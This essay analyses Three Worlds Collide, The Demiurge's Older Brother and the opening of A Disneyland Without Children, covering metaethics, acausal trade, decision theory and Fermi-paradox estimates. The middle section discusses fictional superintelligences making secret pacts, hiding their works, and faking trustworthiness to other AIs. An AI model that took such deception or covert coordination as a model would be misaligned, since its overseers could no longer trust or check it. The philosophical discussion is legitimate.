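The crew consider destroying the star where they are, but Akon points out that this would also cut the Superhappies off from the children. He accepts the offer. Lady 3rd asks whether he is allied with the Babyeater ship, and he says "What?" and "No" without thinking. She immediately destroys the ship. She tells him that changing the Babyeaters will take several weeks and that humanity's turn comes afterwards. As she leaves, the pilot lunges at Akon, and the Confessor raises a stunner behind somebody's back.

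Yudkowsky stopped there and set his readers a puzzle, as he did again six years later with HPMOR. He had written two endings and would post the first the next day. The second would count as the "True" one only if somebody proposed it in the comments before then. Several readers saw that destroying Huygens's star would close the route to human space but leave open the one to the Babyeaters. Yudkowsky later told a reader that he himself had thought of blowing up Earth before he thought of Huygens.

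In the "Normal" ending, the Confessor stuns the pilot and the bargain goes ahead. A quarter of the crew kill themselves when they learn the terms. Many people on Earth also kill themselves, and parents often kill their children. The Superhappies arrive in ships they have redesigned to look beautiful to people. Akon steps into one, cries for the last time, and lives happily ever after.

In the "True" ending, the Confessor stuns Akon and takes command. Back at Huygens, he announces that the starline to Earth will close in 3 hours and 41 minutes and that everyone still in the Huygens system will die. The colony's president replies that this isn't long enough to evacuate a tenth of the children. She says eight hours would be enough to empty the planet, demands nine, and threatens to destroy the ship if she doesn't get them. Her own Confessor stuns her, and the star explodes.

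### Three meanings of "good"

Yudkowsky wrote the novella "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics", the attempt to explain what moral claims are without appealing to anything outside the natural world. He makes his main point when Akon asks the Confessor whether humanity went wrong. The Confessor answers that the aliens' disapproval is no evidence that it did, because they are asking a different question when they say "should". A Babyeater works out what best fits the baby-eating ideal, and a Superhappy works out what makes everybody happiest, so both could reason perfectly and never agree with humans.

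The Babyeaters try to persuade the humans. They send two megabytes of verse arguing, among other things, that a species that breeds by the hundred and eats the surplus will evolve faster and survive longer. Nobody on the ship is persuaded. The novelist Peter Watts praised the story while it was still coming out. His *In Praise of Baby-Eating* points out that the crew also have trouble saying exactly why baby-eating is wrong. On Yudkowsky's account, they don't need a reason that would convince a Babyeater. Akon had hoped that empathy and a sense of fairness would be enough for peace, but these shared traits instead lead the three species to be horrified by one another.

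The novella explains this view well but cannot provide evidence for it. Someone who thinks any intelligent species can discover moral truths, as it can mathematical ones, can answer that the Babyeaters are mistaken and never notice because Yudkowsky wrote them that way.

### Why readers liked the wrong ending

Many readers thought Akon was right to accept. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on the storytelling wiki All The Tropes, calls this one of the most common reactions and tries to explain it. People usually dislike the idea of endless pleasure because they imagine wireheading, in which an electrode stimulates the brain's pleasure centre and the subject loses interest in everything else. But the Superhappies have friends, invent things, and crossed space out of curiosity. The traditional choice was between being Socrates dissatisfied and a pig satisfied. The essayist thinks Yudkowsky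 accidentally offered the life of a satisfied Archimedes instead, which is much harder to turn down.

It is a good argument against the pilot, who closes the ship's final report by shouting "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!", but not against someone who objects to having their mind altered without consent, however pleasant the result. Yudkowsky told readers that the alien Superhappies are as nice as a species can be while remaining completely opposed to human values, and that some readers had ended up agreeing with them.

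The labels are also misleading, because "True" doesn't mean right. Yudkowsky took them from visual novels, games in which a storyline may have several endings and the "true" one is what really happened in that world. He said the naming depends partly on which ending is sadder. Still, he plainly thinks that people lose something important in the other ending.

Readers who choose the "Normal" ending because it avoids killing 15 billion people should also count the suicides. If a quarter of humanity killed themselves, as a quarter of the crew did, more than 15 billion would die if the total population exceeded 60 billion, which is only four planets like Huygens. The crew may be a poor sample, but Akon expects the share on Earth to be higher. However, Yudkowsky chose the one-quarter figure and could have made it one in a thousand. A reader's preference between the endings therefore depends partly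 on a number unrelated to whether pain is worth keeping.

### Does anyone check?

*Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that everyone in the novella is far too confident of understanding everyone else. People are well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right. Lady 3rd offers to "combine and compromise the utility functions" of the three species, meaning what each is trying to maximise. Creatures who talk by having sex may not mean by "compromise" what people mean. If so, the crew may be mistaking a misunderstanding for a clash of values, and they destroy a star without ruling that out.

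The critic proposes that, before negotiating, each species restate the other's position in its own words and the other species rate how accurate the restatement is. If the Babyeaters answer that the humans have missed the main point, the humans know that their plans rest on a bad model. The critic also borrows the psychologist Steven Pinker's distinction between shared and common knowledge. Two generals who each know where the enemy is have shared knowledge, but to attack together they need common knowledge, in which each also knows that the other knows, and so on. Common knowledge matters for a bargain because both parties have to act on it. The crew can blow up a star without the Superhappies' cooperation, so for that they need to be right about the Superhappies, but the Superhappies don't need to know that they are.

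The critic gets part of the plot wrong by saying that the pilot decides to destroy Huygens's star. In chapter 7 the Confessor decides, and the pilot only sits in Akon's chair as a figurehead, though he fully supports the decision. This correction strengthens the criticism, because the Confessor's job was to catch the crew's errors of judgement, and nobody has that job once he takes command. The Confessor admits that Akon was sane, and says he stunned him because Akon would have kept his word.

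The characters do question how reliable the translations are. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the human translation program reports 70% confidence. Akon warns the aliens that his words may be mistranslated and asks for his reply to be sent in three different translations if possible. The crew find that "babies" was a mistranslation and that the victims are closer to preteens. Akon then asks if there is any reasonable reading on which the aliens do *not* eat their children. His expert replies that "there is always the possibility of misunderstanding", but that a misunderstanding here would require the Babyeaters' entire archive to be fiction.

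With the Superhappies, Akon does half of the critic's check without meaning to, when he restates Lady 3rd's position and she tells him he has it wrong. He says that since her people choose to share the pain of others, they too must sometimes prefer pain to pleasure. She replies that they have a general ability to feel what others feel and never bothered to make an exception for pain. They would remove the ability to share pain if they met a species they couldn't help.

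Lady 3rd never restates the human view for Akon to rate, so half of the critic's test never takes place. Contrary to the critic's summary, she doesn't claim to understand that view. Her species is about to rewrite humanity, but she says it is still trying to work out the most important point, which is how humans can prefer pleasure to pain and yet defend pain in their theories. She adds that this gap makes no difference, because human children in pain don't have theories about it and only want it to stop, so a perfect score on the critic's test might not have changed her offer.

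The test can also miss a mistranslation if both sides use the same translator. Suppose the humans had told the Babyeaters "you eat your babies". A program that wrongly turns the alien word into "babies" may turn "babies" back into the alien word, and the Babyeaters would then have rated the sentence as perfectly accurate. The critic's instruction to use one's own words is therefore essential, because the humans would have caught the error only by spelling out what they meant, such as "you eat children who are too young to speak".

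### Whether the trolley has brakes

A commenter replied that the critic was refusing to engage with the premise. Yudkowsky wrote a thought experiment about values that really conflict, the commenter said, so asking whether they conflict avoids the question. The commenter compared this to asking whether the trolley has brakes in the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

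The commenter added that the translator is essentially a superintelligent AI, and that Yudkowsky had therefore already dealt with the objection. This is wrong about the human translator, which is an old program the crew find in an archive, in a world where AI never worked. The Superhappies' program is much better and handles the conversations that matter most, but it began by sending the crew pornography based on a complete misunderstanding of childbirth. One of its components had reached version 16 by the time Lady 3rd made her offer, which suggests both that the program was improving rapidly and that the earlier versions had needed improvement.

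The commenter's last point was that one could ask the same question about any two minds. That is true, but two people have the same kind of brain and usually have years of dealings with each other to learn from. The crew have had only hours with the aliens, and if they are wrong, they can't undo what they do to Huygens.

### What one more message is worth

The crew's choice resembles the earlier ones about the value of information. They can exchange more messages before destroying the star, but not after. However, asking another question may lose them the chance to destroy it, because the Superhappies could notice the plan or reach human space first.

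Let *m* be the chance that the crew have misread an offer humanity would be happy to accept, and *s* the chance that one more exchange would reveal this. Let *d* be the chance that asking closes the option. Destroying the star kills *K* people, and letting the Superhappies carry out a change that humanity really doesn't want is *c* times as bad as that. Then

Average loss if they destroy the star now = K

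Average loss if they ask first = (1 − d)(1 − ms)K + d(1 − m)cK

If destroying the star is better than doing nothing, which requires (1 − m)c to be more than 1, the crew should ask first when

d < ms / [ms + (1 − m)c − 1]

The table shows the largest *d* they should accept if an exchange has an even chance of exposing a mistake.

| Chance of a misreading | Change is twice as bad as losing Huygens | 10 times as bad | 100 times as bad |
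|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 30% | 27% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

If there is a 10% chance of a misreading and asking carries no risk, asking saves 750 million lives on average. But if the change would be ten times as bad as losing Huygens, even a 1% risk that asking removes the option of destroying the star does as much harm, on average, as losing about 1.2 billion lives. That outweighs the benefit, so the crew should act without asking. Readers who prefer the "Normal" ending think the change would be less bad than losing Huygens (*c* below 1), so for them destroying the star is wrong whether or not anybody has misunderstood.

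The best time to ask was before Akon accepted, while the Superhappies were still there. They answered within seconds, and the engineer wanted to wait until they had gone before doing anything to the star, so asking would have taken almost no time. It would have been somewhat dangerous, though, because Lady 3rd draws conclusions from what people avoid telling her.

The president's demand was about time, so asking whether to wait may have been more useful than checking the meaning of "compromise". If the change is ten times as bad as losing Huygens, and nine hours would save everyone there, waiting is better as long as the chance of the Superhappies arriving in the extra five hours or so is below 10%. Her Confessor objects that any increase in that chance outweighs the planet, since the whole future of humanity is at stake. As with Luthor, counting the whole future makes almost any precaution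 look justified.

One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* proposed using the "several weeks" to evacuate Huygens at leisure. That plan would fail in the "Normal" ending, where the Superhappies send an ambassador's ship close behind the humans. It releases a swarm of smaller ships to observe the rest of the human network, after which destroying Huygens's star would be useless. Lady 3rd had said when her people would finish with the Babyeaters, but she never promised to stay away until then. Akon could have asked her when to expect the first visitors, a natural question from a new ally. If there was an even chance that her answer would leave time to evacuate, asking was worth 7.5 billion lives, ten times as much as checking whether they had misread the offer.

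More talking might have helped even if everyone understood each other. Lady 3rd called her proposal a starting point for further negotiations, but Akon accepted it without making a counter-offer. Readers complained that he was awful at bargaining. One suggested letting people keep the ability to feel pain but having it switched off until they choose to turn it on. That would protect the children, whose pain is Lady 3rd's main argument, and leave the adults as they were, though she might have refused.

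### What a story may stipulate

The commenter who brought up the trolley problem is right about the question Yudkowsky set out to illustrate, which is whether moral disagreement can survive perfect understanding. To answer it, a reader has to imagine perfect understanding rather than keep looking for a mistranslation.

But the "True" ending also raises the question of whether the Confessor was right to act, which depends on what he knew. An author can decide what the aliens want without the characters being able to be sure of it. In the trolley problem, the bystander is assumed to know that there are no brakes, whereas the Confessor has some hours of translated conversation and a stranger's word that her people never lie. Readers in 2009 doubted her. One thought that several weeks was suspiciously short for reforming a species and about right for exterminating it. Another answered that hostile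 aliens would not have let the humans go home, and a third replied that they might, to find out where home was. If honest and hostile aliens would both have released the ship, the crew can learn very little from its release.

Yudkowsky thought it would be cheating to describe something evolution could never produce, but otherwise he felt free to invent. He said he needed baby-eating aliens, so he started with them and filled in the explanation afterwards. A reader on TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Three Worlds Collide* doubts that explanation, because animals with huge broods seldom become attached to individual young and so would not think of eating them as a noble sacrifice. The objection hardly affects the argument about morality, which would work with any species whose values were strange enough. The objection matters more when Akon infers from the two species he has met that nearly all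 others will be horrible too. Two species are poor evidence for Akon, and they give readers no evidence at all because Yudkowsky chose both.

Some readers doubted that the sacrifice would work, because they thought the Superhappies would soon find another way through. Their ship was growing fast enough in the nova's debris to split in two every 35 hours, and at that rate one ship becomes a billion in about six weeks. Yudkowsky answered that the network is so vast that another meeting is exceedingly unlikely, and that the Superhappies may not be expanding as fast as they could. He can settle the question because he invented the world, so the Confessor's sacrifice of 15 billion lives brings permanent safety. Someone who made a similar sacrifice in reality might only delay the danger for an unknown length of time.

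The critic also worried, more broadly, that rationalists are too quick to conclude that people who disagree with them must have different values. The critic wrote that most real conflicts involve both different values and misunderstanding, with more misunderstanding than people expect. The critic offered only personal experience as support, but the novella isn't evidence against the claim, because Yudkowsky decided how much of its conflict came from each when he chose his premise. People could try the paraphrase test on each other, which would be a reasonable way to find out how much of a conflict is misunderstanding.

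In the "Normal" ending, the Superhappies keep their side of the bargain, and the people they change seem to come to no harm. Akon and the Confessor could not have known this, but Yudkowsky posted that ending first, so readers had already seen the Superhappies honour their offer when they read about the Confessor destroying a planet to escape it. If he had posted only the "True" ending, readers would have had to judge the Confessor without knowing whether Lady 3rd meant what she said.

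## The Demiurge's Older Brother and a bargain that would explain the Fermi paradox

In Scott Alexander's very short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, an AI bargains with a rival that it has never met and that may not exist, whereas the crew in *Three Worlds Collide* can talk to the aliens they bargain with. Alexander wrote the story in about 2012 and reposted it in 2017 on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

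The story opens more than two billion years ago in the core of a galaxy, where a superintelligence called 9-tsiak wakes up. Its makers, a species on a dying planet, have told it to maximise a variable called A, which they defined in a 3.9-megabyte file. Within milliseconds it works out that it is very unlikely to be the first superintelligence in such an old universe. One that woke even a few days earlier would have an unbeatable lead and would see 9-tsiak as a nuisance. 9-tsiak concludes that an older rival will almost certainly destroy both it and A.

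9-tsiak can still bargain, because over thousands of years it could build weapons that ruin whole regions of space for everyone, and a stronger rival might make concessions to avoid that. Since it expects to negotiate a surrender eventually, it sees no reason to wait. It seals off part of its own mind, simulates the rival it fears most, and sends the simulation its demands. The simulation replies, "Hello, Younger Brother."

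Older Brother is scared too. He made the same calculation when he woke, because only one superintelligence can be the first. Before the simulation shuts itself down, he talks 9-tsiak into three promises: to compromise with every superintelligence that has promised the same, to spare any species that might one day build one, and to hide all its works from such species.

The last scene is set on Earth in 2114. A man named Alban has spent three years trying to work out why no aliens ever came. He asks the Demiurge, a sixty-year-old superintelligence, what happened to them all. It says "I DID", and adds that it can save people without existing. One commenter asked how such a young machine could take credit for billions of years of silence. Others answered that the Demiurge must have held the same imaginary conversation when it woke, and so knows why earlier AIs left Earth alone.

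### Promises between strangers

The two brothers are engaged in acausal trade, a bargain in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of the other's reasoning. According to the AI Alignment Forum's reference page *Acausal trade*, the idea came out of arguments about the prisoner's dilemma. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with twins in separate rooms who know that they reason exactly alike. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing.

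Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. A twin who follows it notices that her choice cannot affect her sister's and that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 either way. Her sister reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, each twin asks which conclusion would be best for their shared reasoning to reach, so they cooperate and each gets $1 million.

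Superintelligences built by different species are not identical, so each has to model the other. In Alexander's later essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), two players in separate rooms have perfect simulations of each other's brains, so both can run the same negotiation and be sure of reaching the same result. 9-tsiak has much less information, because it has to invent a typical older superintelligence from general principles. But it expects to meet real ones some day, when somebody may check whether it kept its word, and this makes its bargain less purely acausal than most.

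Older Brother explains the first promise with a model universe. Two civilisations at about the same stage live around stars a thousand light years apart. They know of each other, but news takes a thousand years to travel between them. When a superintelligence wakes at one star, either it is the first, or the other star produced one within the last thousand years and the newer one is doomed. Since neither AI can tell whether it came first, each promises to protect the other's values if it turns out to be the stronger, as long as that isn't too inconvenient. They might do this by merging their goals, which Alexander calls a "values handshake", or the stronger might leave the weaker alone in its own star system.

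Older Brother puts the chance of annihilation without a deal at 50%. That is right only if the two civilisations are very closely matched. Suppose the second AI is equally likely to wake at any time up to *w* years before or after the first. An AI that wakes to an ordinary sky can rule out any rival more than 1,000 years older, because light from the rival's works would have arrived by now. If *w* is at least 1,000, the chance that it has an older rival is

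1,000 / (1,000 + w)

This is 50% when *w* is 1,000 years, 9% when it is 10,000, and 0.1% when it is a million. A new AI that sees a quiet sky should therefore worry less about any one neighbour, but 9-tsiak has a universe of possible neighbours to worry about.

The third promise changes this, because if older AIs hide their works, a quiet sky is no evidence of being first, and the chance goes back to 50%. A new superintelligence is then unsure of its position and has a reason to join, provided that others already keep the bargain. If nobody keeps it, a new one can be more confident that it is alone and has less reason to start. Alexander shows only the situation in which the bargain already exists.

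### What the deal is worth

Suppose that without a deal the stronger AI gets everything, which it values at 1, and the weaker gets nothing. Under the deal, the stronger gives up *c* and the weaker keeps *s*. If each has a 50% chance of being the stronger,

Average result without a deal = ½

Average result with a deal = ½(1 − c) + ½s

The deal raises the average by ½(*s* − *c*), so it helps only if *s* is greater than *c*. If the AIs just divide up the stars, and each values every star equally, *s* equals *c* and neither gains by promising. A commenter made this point about an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, which would prefer a 50.001% chance of filling the universe with them to the certainty of filling half.

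There are several ways for *s* to exceed *c*. The AIs may want different things, so that each gives up little by compromising. If they could use every star so that each AI got 70% of what it would get from having the star to itself, *c* would be 0.3 and *s* would be 0.7. The AIs may also be risk-averse. If an AI's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, half the universe is worth about 0.71 to it, more than the 0.5 it can expect from an all-or-nothing gamble.

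Finally, a deal can avert a war. If the stronger side would lose *w* even by winning, the condition becomes *s* + *w* > *c*. Alexander's essay lists some of these losses. An AI might spend resources on weapons instead of its goals, win but be too weak to resist a third party, or face an opponent that destroys everything as it loses. In his example, an AI with a 60% chance of beating another merges with it instead, and the merged AI has a 60-40 mix of their goals. If both value resources in proportion to their amount, a 60% share is worth exactly as much as a 60% chance of everything, so the gain has to come from avoiding the war or using resources more efficiently.

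The odds are rarely even, though. Ignoring war, if an AI has probability *p* of being the stronger, the deal is worth making only if *s*/*c* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Chance of being the stronger | How many times larger than *c* the weaker side's share *s* must be |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Several commenters noticed that an AI created early in the history of the universe has little reason to agree to the bargain, because it knows it is probably among the oldest. It is also the AI whose agreement matters most, since nobody can stop it.

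The bargain depends on ignorance too. A test that uses no resources can never harm someone who decides alone, but it can spoil a bargain. If 9-tsiak would abandon the deal on learning that it is the stronger party, anyone who predicts this will not make the deal with it. To benefit, 9-tsiak has to be an AI that would keep its promise even after learning that it is stronger.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and the unborn

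Older Brother then makes his most peculiar demand, that 9-tsiak spare the makers of any future superintelligence. A biological species has created him or will create him, and he cannot promote his values if someone kills that species first. 9-tsiak refuses, because "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". Older Brother replies that if he does exist, he will destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared his makers. 9-tsiak points out that by then his makers' survival won't matter to him, so he will have no reason to carry out the threat. Older Brother tells it to look up Parfit's hitchhiker.

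The puzzle is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a selfish person is dying of thirst in the desert when an equally selfish driver pulls up. The driver, Paul Ekman, is a psychologist who is extremely good at reading honesty in faces. He offers a lift to town if the hitchhiker can honestly promise to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker will gain nothing by paying. Anyone who would refuse to pay at that point cannot honestly make the promise, so Ekman leaves them to die.

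Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hitchhiker should pay, because the driver's prediction depends on what the hitchhiker would do in town, and people who would pay are the ones who get there. If the hitchhiker values survival at $1,000,000, being someone who pays is worthwhile even if the driver reads faces correctly only slightly more than 50% of the time.

Older Brother casts himself as the hitchhiker and an older AI that might wipe out his makers as the driver. His side of the bargain is to carry out a threat that no longer benefits him. But the hitchhiker is already alive when the driver looks at his face. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in a post also called *Acausal trade*, argues that this is decisive. He writes that insurance against never existing "always arrives too late", because an AI that exists has already had the good luck to be created and gains nothing from a deal with one that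 doesn't.

The driver's position is different as well. An AI that wipes out a species has nothing to fear from the superintelligence the species would have built, because nobody will ever build it. Only another AI that exists, is stronger, and punishes such behaviour on principle could threaten it. Armstrong allows for this, and accepts that joining the deal could be profitable if a large network of AIs enforced it. 9-tsiak should then sign if its chance of meeting an enforcer, multiplied by what the enforcer would take from it, is more than it would gain by clearing the planets. This calculation doesn't require AIs that were never built to have any power.

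Functional decision theory may even give an AI reason to refuse Older Brother's bargain. Yudkowsky and Soares note that agents who follow the theory resist blackmail. Nobody gains by threatening someone who is known never to pay. One of Alexander's readers wrote, "I don't negotiate with counterfactual terrorists." This objection works only if Older Brother would give up on AIs that always refuse, as a blackmailer would. He might instead act like a policeman, who arrests murderers even though the threat of arrest did not deter them.

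The promise to hide also has a problem. Older Brother wants no radio signals and no vanishing stars, because they might lead his makers to start a new religion and give him different values. A commenter replied that an AI whose makers had started such a religion would owe its existence to the interference. If 9-tsiak must protect every AI that might exist, it must protect that one too, so it would have to both interfere and not interfere. 9-tsiak grants Older Brother's request only because he is the one it happened to simulate.

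### Guessing what an unknown mind wants

A more general objection to acausal trade is that nobody can predict a mind they know nothing about. A LessWrong post, *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, defends such trades as bets on weak evidence. In its main example, a historian learns that a vanished civilisation cared a lot about having apples in particular places and would give to charity in return. The historian thinks the civilisation's descendants are probably still around, so putting out an apple may be a reasonable bet.

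A commenter objected that the historian has records, whereas parties to a real acausal trade have none. The commenter argued that one in 10¹⁰⁰ possible civilisations might care about apples, and perhaps half of those would hate to find an apple in that spot. Another commenter compared this to the problem with Pascal's wager, because for every unseen partner who wants one thing, any number of others want something different.

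One reply is that an AI can weigh possible partners by how likely they are, as the Alignment Forum's page suggests, and do small favours for the likelier ones. Some partners are also easy to predict. If an AI runs as many copies, each copy knows a good deal about how the others will think. Alexander's bargain is less vulnerable to the objection than most, because 9-tsiak doesn't need to know all of what Older Brother wants, only that he wants to survive, that somebody built him, and that he once wondered whether he was the first. Those are reasonable guesses about many superintelligences, but not all. One reader described an AI with such badly chosen goals that it would gladly die if it could destroy the nearby galaxies too.

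Even AIs that want a deal have to settle on the same one without talking. Older Brother offers two, merging values and dividing territory, and never explains how strangers would choose between them. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem in which the parties are unsure about each other. He suggests that they might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises

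(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where each *u* is what a party gets from the deal and each *d* is what it would get without one. It is a natural candidate for a Schelling point, an option people choose without consulting each other because it stands out. But Treutlein also finds that some members of a large group can occasionally do better by breaking away together, and that the gains shrink as each party becomes less sure that the other exists.

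The parties must also agree on the *d*s, which depend on how war between superintelligences would work. One of Alexander's readers considered three cases. If attacking is easy, each side can ruin the other, and they may split everything about equally. If defending is easy, the weaker AI can burn only its own stars and will get much less. If nobody can destroy a star quickly, the weaker AI has no leverage. 9-tsiak has been awake for a few milliseconds and has built no weapons, so it is guessing about this too.

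People also worry that a partner will cheat at the last moment. The usual reply is that a good enough predictor would foresee this and never make the deal, but that requires very accurate prediction. A reader pointed out that an AI able to fake trustworthiness would do better than an honest one. AIs would then compete to deceive and to detect deception, and Alexander assumes that the detectors win. Here and elsewhere, he can make the negotiation succeed because he writes both sides of it. 9-tsiak also produces both sides, since it negotiates with a simulation it runs itself, and it should worry about this more than it does.

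### Hidden aliens and no aliens

The story is an appealing answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations, because it explains how the sky could look empty even if it were full of them. But the sky would look the same if there were no alien civilizations, so we can't tell from its appearance which explanation is right.

For example, someone might begin by giving a 60% chance to aliens we would see, 38% to no aliens and 2% to hidden ones. The empty sky rules out the visible aliens, which leaves a 95% chance of no aliens and a 5% chance of hidden ones. Both figures have gone up, but the odds between them are still 19 to 1, so anyone who thinks hidden aliens are likely must have some other reason.

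Hiding must also be nearly universal. If 1,000 superintelligences were near enough for us to notice and each had a 99% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all of them would stay hidden is about one in 23,000. Alexander's partial answer is that those who keep the bargain will punish those who don't, which makes his theory better than one in which every alien happens to be shy. But punishment travels no faster than light, so it can't overtake the light that has already left a cheat's structures. Someone would have to block that light near Earth, and Older Brother says only to "use some magic to cover them up".

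### Dissolving the paradox

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that there may be nothing to explain. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here *R\** is the number of stars that form each year, *f_p* is the share of them with planets, and *n_e* is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the share of habitable planets that develop life, the share of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the share of intelligent species that become detectable. *L* is how many years they stay detectable. Most people who use the equation enter a single best guess for each factor, as though they were certain of it.

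In a toy example, the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If all nine have the middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 10⁻⁴³. But in simulations that draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. A few low factors can make the product tiny, and using a single best guess for each factor hides that possibility.

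Sandberg and colleagues then did the same for the real equation. They gave the widest range to the rate at which life begins, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how it happened. Life might start in any warm puddle, or it might need a chemical accident so rare that it happens once in a billion galaxies. The average came out at 27 million civilisations per galaxy, yet the model gave a 52% chance that we are alone in ours and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

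They also accounted for our not having seen any aliens. Failing to find signals from nearby stars barely changes the probability that we are alone, but the absence of interstellar settlers raises it to as much as 99.6% for the galaxy and 85% for the observable universe. If all aliens were sure to hide, seeing none would not be evidence either way, and the probabilities would stay at 52% and 38%. So by this model, even if any alien civilization would keep Alexander's bargain, we are slightly more likely than not to be alone in the galaxy.

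The weak point is that the result depends mostly on the enormous range for the origin of life. With every other factor at its most optimistic published value, there is still a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. In an FAQ about the paper, Sandberg answers the complaint that a calculation based on guesses can only produce another guess. He says that the result describes what we know rather than what is out there, and that recombining other researchers' published guesses, which are probably too optimistic, still gives about a 30% chance that we are alone. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) gives another reason to take the low end of the origin-of-life range seriously. Someone who drops an unknown chemical into many beakers of water should expect it to dissolve nearly every time or almost never, and life may similarly arise on nearly all suitable planets or on hardly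 any.

Baak and Snoek (2026) object in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* that Sandberg and colleagues ignored the one civilisation we know about. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is *n*, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. This chance is under 5% when *n* is below about 0.05, so Baak and Snoek discard those values.

| Estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
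|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues | 52% | 38% |
| Baak and Snoek, repeating the calculation | 48% | 26% |
| Baak and Snoek, counting humanity as evidence | 32% | 2.4% |

The last figure is less decisive than it sounds. It is the share of the remaining estimates in which *n* is below 1, and when *n* is exactly 1, Baak and Snoek put the chance that anyone else exists at only 42%. They also acknowledge that philosophers dispute their premise. People can only find themselves in a place where people arose, and if the universe extends far beyond what we can see, someone would be asking this question even if civilisations were extremely rare. Their correction matters little for Alexander's story, because it leaves a one in three chance that our galaxy is empty, and aliens billions of light years away may not need to hide.

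Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. In their model, we hear from a civilisation only if it is within 500 light years and its signals arrive during the roughly 65 years in which we could have received them. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance of contact so far was below 42%, and below 6% if life elsewhere typically takes about as long to develop as it did on Earth. That explains why we might not have picked up a signal, but not why nobody has come, because the model leaves out travel. A superintelligence that kept expanding could have crossed the galaxy many times over by now.

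The rarity of civilisations is therefore the better explanation for why we see no aliens. It requires only that some step towards civilisation is very difficult, while Alexander's explanation requires many superintelligences, nearly all of which reason alike, keep their promises and can disguise a galaxy. Finding life on Mars that had begun independently of ours would weaken the case for rarity, because it would suggest that life starts easily. A later step, such as the evolution of intelligence, might still be very difficult, but hidden aliens would become more probable.

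## A Disneyland Without Children and the search of a dead planet

The hidden superintelligences in Alexander's story deliberately make the sky look empty. In *A Disneyland Without Children*, a short story posted on LessWrong in June 2023, L Rudolf L imagines that the sky looks empty because some machines never go anywhere, though he also imagines others that travel.

Astronomers notice stars dimming across a region of space 30 light-years wide. Their remaining light is shifting towards the infrared, and the region is spreading at a third of the speed of light. At its centre is a planet that once showed signs of intelligent life, then went quiet and lost its oxygen. The astronomers call the region the Blight, and their civilisation starts a hundred projects to deal with it. One project sends three scouts to another planet that may have intelligent life but has never answered a signal, in case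 somebody there can help. Bob dies in frozen storage on the way, leaving Alice and Charlie.

Alice and Charlie find a planet of automated factories making toys for no one, and a record of the people whose economy stopped needing them. The record includes Lincoln's "government of the people" and a man saying "I have a dream", so the dead planet is Earth and the two scouts are aliens. One commenter missed this and complained that another world should not have had an Einstein. The scouts go home with nothing they can use against the Blight.

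### A long shot with little to lose

The mission was always unlikely to work, but it was a sensible gamble. The choice resembles that of a species in danger deciding whether to read an alien message. Suppose the scouts' home has a 1% chance of surviving without help, and the mission has a 1% chance of bringing back something fatal. By the formula for reading a message, the mission improves the odds of survival if it has more than about a one in 10,000 chance of finding a remedy. The ship uses resources that could have gone to other projects, but nobody knows which project will work.

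Alice is afraid when the first drones fall through the atmosphere, because she imagines fighter jets coming up to meet them. A fight could kill her and Charlie, but their home would lose little, since the Blight is coming anyway.

Time limits the search more than danger does. The Blight takes three years to cross each light-year between its source and the scouts' home, and the light that warns of it takes one, so home gets two years' warning per light-year. A ship moving at almost the speed of light takes one year per light-year to reach the dead planet, and its radio report takes another to come back. The report can therefore arrive in time only if the dead planet is closer to home than the Blight's source, by enough to leave some decades for noticing the problem and building the ship. L says only that both distances are hundreds of light-years.

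### From silence to a skeleton

The scouts broadcast on every frequency and flash their engines, but nobody replies, so the planet could be empty or its people could be hiding. Charlie then finds satellites at the exact height where an orbit keeps pace with the planet's rotation. They could not have got there by accident, so somebody here had spacecraft. He finds none lower down, where traces of air slowly drag satellites to the ground, so the launches probably stopped long ago.

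Charlie suggests that the planet is a mining outpost, and Alice wonders if its people live underground or in the sea. A probe dropped in the ocean finds a few fish. A convoy of trucks crushes the first rover without any visible reaction, which makes an army of defenders less likely. The second rover enters a factory and films an assembly line making purple plush animals. Robots at a mine would have no use for those, and people usually make toys for children. After five days the scouts have a long list of products, including clothes that travel between warehouses until machines recycle them, and new cars that nobody drives.

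By now the scouts know a good deal about the makers, but not why they vanished. Charlie taps a cable near a data centre and finds unencrypted messages in what looks like ordinary language. His software can work out some of the grammar, but it can't infer meanings from word frequencies. So the scouts steal an instruction leaflet from a furniture factory, match the words to the pictures, and learn "cupboard", "hammer" and "nail".

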